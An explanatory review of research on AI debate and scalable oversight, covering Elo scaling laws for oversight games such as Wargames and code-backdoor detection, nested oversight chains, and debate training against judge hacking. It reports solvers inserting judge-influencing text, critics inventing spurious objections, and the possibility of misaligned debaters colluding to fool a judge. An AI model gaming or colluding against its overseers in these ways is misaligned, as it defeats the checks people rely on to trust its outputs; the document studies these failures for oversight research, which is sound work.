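Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead gives it 64%, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predictions. Elo is a logarithmic scale of strength, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, so 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength.

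A model that is good at spotting deception may be poor at deceiving, so each model gets one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. The team chose the ratings that best reproduced the recorded win rates. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Elo points are rescaled log-odds, with 100 points equal to about 0.58. The formula therefore assumes that a given improvement in the judge adds the same log-odds whoever the debaters are. In the earlier toy model of judges who cannot see the story, however, better debaters made a judge's skill more valuable. Elo ratings can't represent that kind of interaction, so it would appear only as a poor fit.

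### A curve with two flat stretches

Engels and colleagues propose that skill in an oversight game depends on general ability *g* in three stages:

- Below some level g₁, the model is too weak to play, and its rating in the game stays at a low value.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating rises by α points for every point of general ability.
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and its rating stays at a high value.

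They tested the idea on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game. The weakest models often wrote programs that broke the rules. Among mid-level models, performance improved with general ability. The strongest models all found the winning strategy, so they could not improve further.

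If debate judges follow the same curve, equal upgrades can have very different effects. Suppose g₁ is 1100, g₂ is 1300 and α is 0.5. Upgrading the judge from 1000 to 1100 or from 1300 to 1400 does nothing, but upgrading it from 1100 to 1200 adds 50 points in the game, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 57%. A lab that tested only the upgrade from 1000 to 1100 would conclude that judge strength doesn't matter.

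The team reports all three stages only in the counting game. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to choose between a straight line, a curve with one flat stretch and a curve with two. For debate, they describe judges improving with general ability but no level at which the improvement starts or stops. So the curve is a reasonable hypothesis about where thresholds could come from, but there is little direct evidence that debate judges have a threshold.

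### Debate: better judges, unchanged debaters

In the debate game, 13 models served as both judges and debaters. The game used 20 questions from each of four datasets: common misconceptions, yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the QuALITY stories and artificial logic puzzles. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could not see any accompanying article. Unlike the judges in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, these judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

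The judges' ratings rose with general ability on all four datasets, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. In a summary post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team calls this very promising for oversight. If this pattern holds, upgrading judges and debaters together makes verdicts more accurate.

The line is probably flat because of how debate works. Each test paired one judge model with one debater model, so a stronger "Houdini" presumably meant both a better liar and a better opponent to expose the lie. In the other games, no model on the Houdini's side helps the Guard. Two earlier studies that kept the judge fixed found that stronger debaters raised accuracy, though Kenton and colleagues found only a modest effect. On Engels and colleagues' scale, the debaters' ratings would then fall as their ability rose.

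However, the same pattern would appear if the judges ignored the debates. A stronger model already knows more of the answers, so its rating as judge would rise, while the debaters' ratings would stay flat because nothing they wrote made a difference. The best evidence against this explanation is the stories, where knowing more doesn't help, but that evidence comes from 20 questions. The team did not report how the judges did without debates, so the protocol gain is unknown. It could be negative, as it was for six of the eight AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study.

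### Upgrading the judge, then both sides

The judge's and debaters' ratings in the debate game each have their own slope, the rate at which they rise with general ability, so keeping the gap in general ability constant doesn't keep the success rate constant. Suppose the judge has a rating of 1100 in the game and the debaters have 1000, so the judge is right 64% of the time. The judge's rating rises by half a point for each point of general ability, so an upgrade that raises general ability by 200 points adds 100 points to it. These numbers and the three slopes for the debaters are invented.

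| Upgrade | Judge's rating | Debaters' rating | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1100 | 1000 | 64% |
| Judge only | 1200 | 1000 | 76% |
| Both, and debaters gain nothing in the game | 1200 | 1000 | 76% |
| Both, and debaters gain half a point per point | 1200 | 1100 | 64% |
| Both, and debaters gain one point per point | 1200 | 1200 | 50% |

The third row shows the case that Engels and colleagues report for debate. If the judge were already on its upper plateau, the upgrade would not raise its rating. If the debaters received the same upgrade and still gained half a rating point per point of upgrade, the judge would fall from 64% to 50%.

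The slopes can also help compare protocols. If a judge's rating rises faster under debate than under a baseline such as consultancy, with the opponents' ratings held fixed, debate and judge strength are complements in log-odds. Engels and colleagues recommend games that favour the Guard from the start, with a steep slope for Guards and a shallow one for Houdinis. They did not run two protocols on the same questions, so their slopes can't show whether debate is better than consultancy in this respect.

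### A chain of overseers

When the gap between the judge and the system is too wide, a developer could add intermediate overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target system. Each step is safer because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed.

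Engels and colleagues calculated when this trade-off pays. In the simplest case, both sides' ratings rise by one point per point of general ability. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the target, and let L be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. With *n* equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

p(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − L) / 400)]^(−n)

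The table applies the formula to a target 800 points above the first overseer.

| Steps | Success per step (L = 400) | Success of whole chain (L = 400) | Success of whole chain (L = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

With a 400-point lead, four steps are best, and they more than triple the chance of success. A single overseer would need to be about 280 points better at the game to do as well. The chain still fails two times out of three, even though the Guard would beat a Houdini of its own ability 10 times out of 11. If the Guard has no lead, each extra step lowers the chance of success. The team proves that one step is best in that case and when the game strongly favours the Houdini. In games that strongly favour the Guard, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points of the gap.

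Here the chain substitutes for judge strength. If the first overseer were 400 points stronger, halving the gap, it would succeed 50% of the time in a single step and 58% of the time with the best chain, which has two steps. The chain would then add 8 percentage points, compared with 24 for the weaker overseer. It would also remove a smaller share of errors and produce a smaller gain in log-odds.

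If the first overseer is already on its upper flat stretch, a single step is better than a chain, because a smarter overseer would play no better. A single step is also best if the Houdinis' ratings don't depend on their ability. The first overseer then faces an opponent as hard to beat as the one the last overseer would face, so putting other models in between only adds chances to fail. If the debaters' ratings really are flat, nested oversight therefore doesn't help with debate.

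### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses the slopes from its experiments and the best number of steps to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Arena points stronger than the first overseer. The conference abstract gives success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer), 10.0% for finding backdoors planted in code, and 9.4% for Wargames (a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape its monitor).

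A judge who picks a side at random in Debate is right 50% of the time, whereas random players in the other three games almost never win. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest score of the four, but it is only about 3% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Oversight therefore probably works less well in Debate than in Wargames, which scored 9.4%. Engels and colleagues mention the 50% floor when they explain why the predicted rate for Debate levels off there.

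The Elo formula doesn't fit a game with a 50% floor well. Under the formula, a judge rated 400 points below the debaters has a 9% chance of being right, but a judge can be right that rarely only if the debaters actively mislead it. Judges who fail to follow the debate end up near 50%. Because these judges' results are compressed between 50% and 100%, their ratings as Guards are not comparable with those in the other games.

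All four figures are also extrapolations. Arena ratings in the study ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, so the widest gap between any two models was 274 points. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue well beyond that gap without flattening. The post also puts the success rate close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, which conflicts with the 50% floor for debate.

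### Few models, simple games

The fitted lines are based on little data. Of the 13 models in the debate game, 10 came from Google or Meta. Meta's small models were at the bottom of the range and none of its models were at the top, so differences between companies could be mistaken for differences in ability. Answering 14 of a dataset's 20 questions correctly instead of 12 raises a judge's rating by about 77 points, more than a quarter of the range of general ability in the study. The slope would not mean much unless the judges improved on the same few questions.

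Chatbot Arena ratings are also a noisy measure of general ability. A few models in the counting game did not fit the curve, and the team suspects that some of them have high Arena ratings because people like their style. Such errors tend to make fitted slopes too shallow, which might contribute to the debaters' flat line. But the judges' ratings rose against the same leaderboard, so these errors can't easily explain the difference between judges and debaters.

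The debaters lied because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to fine-tune models to behave adversarially, but could not because many of the models were proprietary. A system trained to deceive its judge could have a steeper slope than one that is only prompted to.

The calculations for nested oversight are the furthest from anything tested, because the experiments cover only single steps. The formula treats the steps as independent, although a model that slipped past one overseer might help the next one past the judge, or share its blind spots. It also treats each step as one game that is won or lost, whereas a real developer would ask a judge thousands of questions before trusting a model to oversee others. A single verdict would not normally break the chain or show that the model is trustworthy. The number of errors the judge can make at each stage before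 a bad system becomes the next overseer depends on how training uses its verdicts, which these games leave out.

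## Does debate protect a weak judge once models are trained against it?

When a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, the models being trained adapt to its mistakes. A judge that wrongly approves one answer in 1,000 looks excellent in a one-off test, but each training update makes the kinds of answer it rewards more common. Suppose the judge's mistakes all involve one style of wrong answer, and each training step raises the odds of that style by 20%. After 38 steps, half of all answers will be of that style, and the judge will approve them.

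This is judge hacking, in which a system learns to win the judge's approval by means other than being right. It can happen even when a model is trained on its own verdicts. Such training assumes that the model's opinion of an answer tracks whether the answer is correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this assumption fails structurally when the judge has no reference answer to compare with.

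### What training needs from a judge

A developer who trains with debate can discard the critic afterwards and deploy only the model that proposes answers. The protocol gain is then that model's accuracy after training with debate minus its accuracy after training without it. A model can still learn well from a judge that makes many mistakes, as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones on average. The table shows three hypothetical judges, each scoring 100 answers of which 70 are right.

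| | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Extra reward for being right | Judge's accuracy | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80% | 0.57 |
| After the solver has learned to fool it | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 72% | 0.25 |
| After the critic has learned to fool it | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 48% | 0.21 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The third judge is far less accurate than the second, but the two give the same extra reward for a right answer and have similar MCCs. A small extra reward is risky. If a persuasive style adds 30 percentage points to an answer's chance of approval and being right adds only 20, training will favour the style.

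### Math training with a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate under this kind of pressure at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

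In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique, which the judge read along with the solution. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the votes determined the rewards. For example, if six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Training updated the shared model in both roles. A third version rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, as an approximate upper limit.

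| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who saw the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. That share is imprecise because training on true answers was run only once. If the true peak for that training were 75.9%, the lower end of its confidence interval, debate would have closed about 65% of the gap. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate's true peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

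The two-point difference at the peak also understates the benefit of debate. In the baseline, the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily and its approvals kept rising, while the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The paper shows these curves only in charts. The peak figures assume that training stops at the best moment, which takes true answers to identify. Without them, a developer would probably train past the baseline's peak and lose accuracy without knowing it.

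Behaviour changed visibly during the decline. By 30% of the way through the baseline's training, about 90% of solutions contained the same attempt to influence the judge, unrelated to the math, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained with debate did not show these behaviours late in training, though they still took shortcuts.

Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less opportunity to hack the judge in a given number of steps. The paper reports no baseline trained at the reduced rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay this explains. I expect slower training to explain less of the higher peak than of the delay, though a lower learning rate alone can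 sometimes raise a peak.

Further runs used only a fifth of the training problems. The model trained on true answers then generalised much worse to new problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost much less of its reward on them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question, but mathematical skills are more specific. A model may therefore need only a few hackable problems to learn a trick that works on nearly all others.

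### Making the judge weaker still

The team then repeated the experiment with a weakened judge. It was the same model, but it could no longer reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The team also added a version with a rebuttal, in which the solver answered the critique before the judge decided.

| What the judge read | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
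|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Correlation with the truth fell steadily | Correlation fell faster |
| Solution and critique | Correlation stable for much longer | Better than solution only, but much less stable than with the standard judge |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | No advantage over a critique alone | Best of the three, with accuracy close to the standard judge's with a critique |

The paper charts how much sooner the baseline deteriorated with the weakened judge but gives no number. It also doesn't report the weakened judge's peak accuracies, so we can't tell whether the first critique helped that judge by more or less than the 2.1 points it added with the standard judge.

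The pattern is clearer for the rebuttal. It added nothing with the stronger judge, but with the weaker judge it helped enough to nearly make up for the lost reasoning. The extra round and judge strength were substitutes, at least between these two judges. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals were almost no help at test time, but this result suggests that they can still matter in training.

The rebuttal did not fully restore the judge's correlation with the truth, which started lower than the standard judge's with a critique and then declined at a similar rate. The team infers that the rate of decline may matter more for the solver's final accuracy than the starting level, although a lower level slows learning.

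Comparing a model with a weakened version of itself avoids a problem in earlier comparisons, where the effect of a judge's strength was hard to separate from the effect of which company built it. But the weakened judge presumably still knew as much math. A smaller model would also know less, and a rebuttal may not make up for missing knowledge as well as it did for missing reasoning.

Another study supports the idea that a critic helps a judge more when the judge can't reason at length. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used best-of-N selection instead of training. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated which solutions would win most often before a weaker judge. In most tests the judge had to answer with a single word. When it could reason first,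 on ten coding problems, accuracy rose in the version without a critic but changed little in the versions with one, so the critic's advantage shrank.

### Players told to be wrong

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers, and in some runs told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training overrode these instructions, apparently because it was easier to win with correct answers. Solvers began with much lower accuracy but reached about the same peak as before, and late in training their solutions looked like those of a solver with normal instructions.

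With the weakened judge, critics given the misleading instructions kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts got worse. But the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This result matches the third row of the invented table, where a judge fooled by a critic still rewards right answers more than wrong ones.

The researchers call this a mild test, because an instruction to mislead is easier to train away than a learned habit of deception. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. Models that were already badly misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so the method depends on starting with models that are not.

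### When the critic hacks the judge

In these debates the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. Critics prompted to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

In preliminary runs with no length limit on critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, right answers get hardly more reward than wrong ones, so the solver has little to learn from.

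The team therefore limited each critique and rebuttal to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer overruns more heavily. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits worked about equally well on the main measures, though at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

The researchers accept that the 100-word limit may stop a critic from explaining subtle mistakes that the judge would have understood. Suppose a solution to a problem about seating guests around a table double-counts some arrangements because two of its cases overlap. A critic may need one paragraph to explain the overlap and another to show that it changes the total. With only 100 words, it might have to assert the error without demonstrating it, which makes a valid objection look much like an invented one.

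Kenton and colleagues mention strong enough judges as one possible way to allow longer exchanges, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). Wells, Velja and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on competition math, with either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or an unchanged copy of Qwen3-30B as judge. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, several times the DeepMind limit.

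With the weaker judge, debate produced a more accurate solver than consultancy did, but a less accurate one than training on true answers. With the stronger judge, all the versions did about equally well. Debate's advantage shrank as the judge improved, but a ceiling effect probably explains much of this, because the stronger judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start.

In both cases the critic learned to win with harsh objections that had little substance, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The weaker judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 training steps, while the stronger judge's deteriorated more slowly and to a lesser degree. These results come from a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort refining the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

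The stronger judge got worse during training even though it was as capable as the debaters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the process prevents this. On that view, a better judge would allow longer critiques or more training before hacking begins, but the critic would still need some restriction. Consistent with this, critics easily swayed the weakened DeepMind judge even with a word limit, so a limit that works for one judge may be too loose for a weaker one.

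Wells and colleagues' solvers kept improving even as the judge's verdicts got worse, whereas DeepMind's solvers collapsed when critiques had no limit. One reason may be that Wells and colleagues rewarded each solution relative to other attempts at the same problem, so even when the judge rejected nearly all of them, a solution could earn a positive reward by doing slightly better than the rest. Their runs also lasted only around 100 steps, and the solver might have stopped improving later.

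The Wells team blames the rules of the debate more than the judge, because the rules give the critic no incentive to be honest and let it speak last. The team suggests penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They don't yet know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether each fix would lead to a subtler failure.

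They have also begun to doubt that the judge should be weaker. Developers seem to regard their newest models as no less aligned than older ones, so a lab might prefer its most capable model as judge. A weaker judge would then mainly stand in for a human overseeing a much stronger system.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Debate was supposed to protect the judge through competition between two improving players, but Gould and colleagues could not confirm that the competition matters. When they selected the coding solutions that a judge without a critic liked best, the judge's approval rose and accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques did no measurably better than using ordinary ones. With only 28 questions, they could easily have missed a small benefit.

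In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers wrote that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one helped little, except on coding problems with a rebuttal. Averaging makes the judge's score less noisy, much as the repeated votes did in the DeepMind study.

DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest the opposite. Debates with a critic that never updated did about as well as the baseline or worse, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must be trained together with the solver. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N selection chooses among answers to one question at a time, so the solver can't learn a trick that works across thousands of questions. In long training, a solver could learn the habits of a fixed critic, and only a critic that adapts could keep up. Neither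 team has tested this explanation directly.

A coding problem from the Gould study shows that a judge can reach a correct verdict with little checking. A token starts at the centre of a tree with several equal arms and moves at random, and the program must compute the expected number of moves until the token has visited every point. For two arms with one point each, the program gives 6. A weak critic also calculated 6 and called the program right in that case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right answer is 5, because the token takes one move to reach the first point and four more, on average, to reach the other. The stronger critic was right that the program fails, but its calculation was wrong, and a judge limited to one word could not work through it.

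A critic that knows the truth may also struggle to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic, it learned to label solutions reasonably well if rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly if rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its mind. A more receptive judge might make better use of a skilled critic, in which case critic skill and judge strength would be complements, even though the rebuttal round was a substitute for judge strength.

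### Improving the judge as well

Two earlier studies, using models now several generations old, trained debaters on QuALITY stories that the judge could not read, and both also trained the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts, because the unmodified model had agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They then kept this judge fixed while training Llama 3 8B to win the debates it judged. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training consultants the same way brought no such improvement.

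Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than untrained debaters, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer than untrained consultants. A different judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge had (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that they had learned to please the training judge in particular. However, the judge in these experiments was much more capable than the debaters, so the study provides little evidence about whether debate protects a weak judge.

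The other study, Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained the judge alongside the debaters. Both began as versions of Claude 2. The study trained the judge to pick the right answer after reading the arguments, and gave a second judge the same training on the questions alone.

| Judge's training steps | With the debaters' arguments | Questions alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
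| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

All versions of the judge read debates from the same debaters, so the improvement came from the judge. The gain from the arguments nearly doubled as the judge got better at using them, so debate and judge skill are complements. As in other experiments with hidden stories, the judge without the arguments had no way to improve on new questions. The most trained judge was also more robust when one debater was stronger than the other, though stronger debaters overall did not clearly make any of the judges more accurate.

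Training a judge this way requires questions with known answers. Anthropic planned to train the judge on such tasks, then freeze it while the debaters continued training on a new task, hoping its skill at weighing arguments would carry over. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the debaters' training would then start to search for the frozen judge's remaining mistakes, so even a better judge would need some protection during that training.
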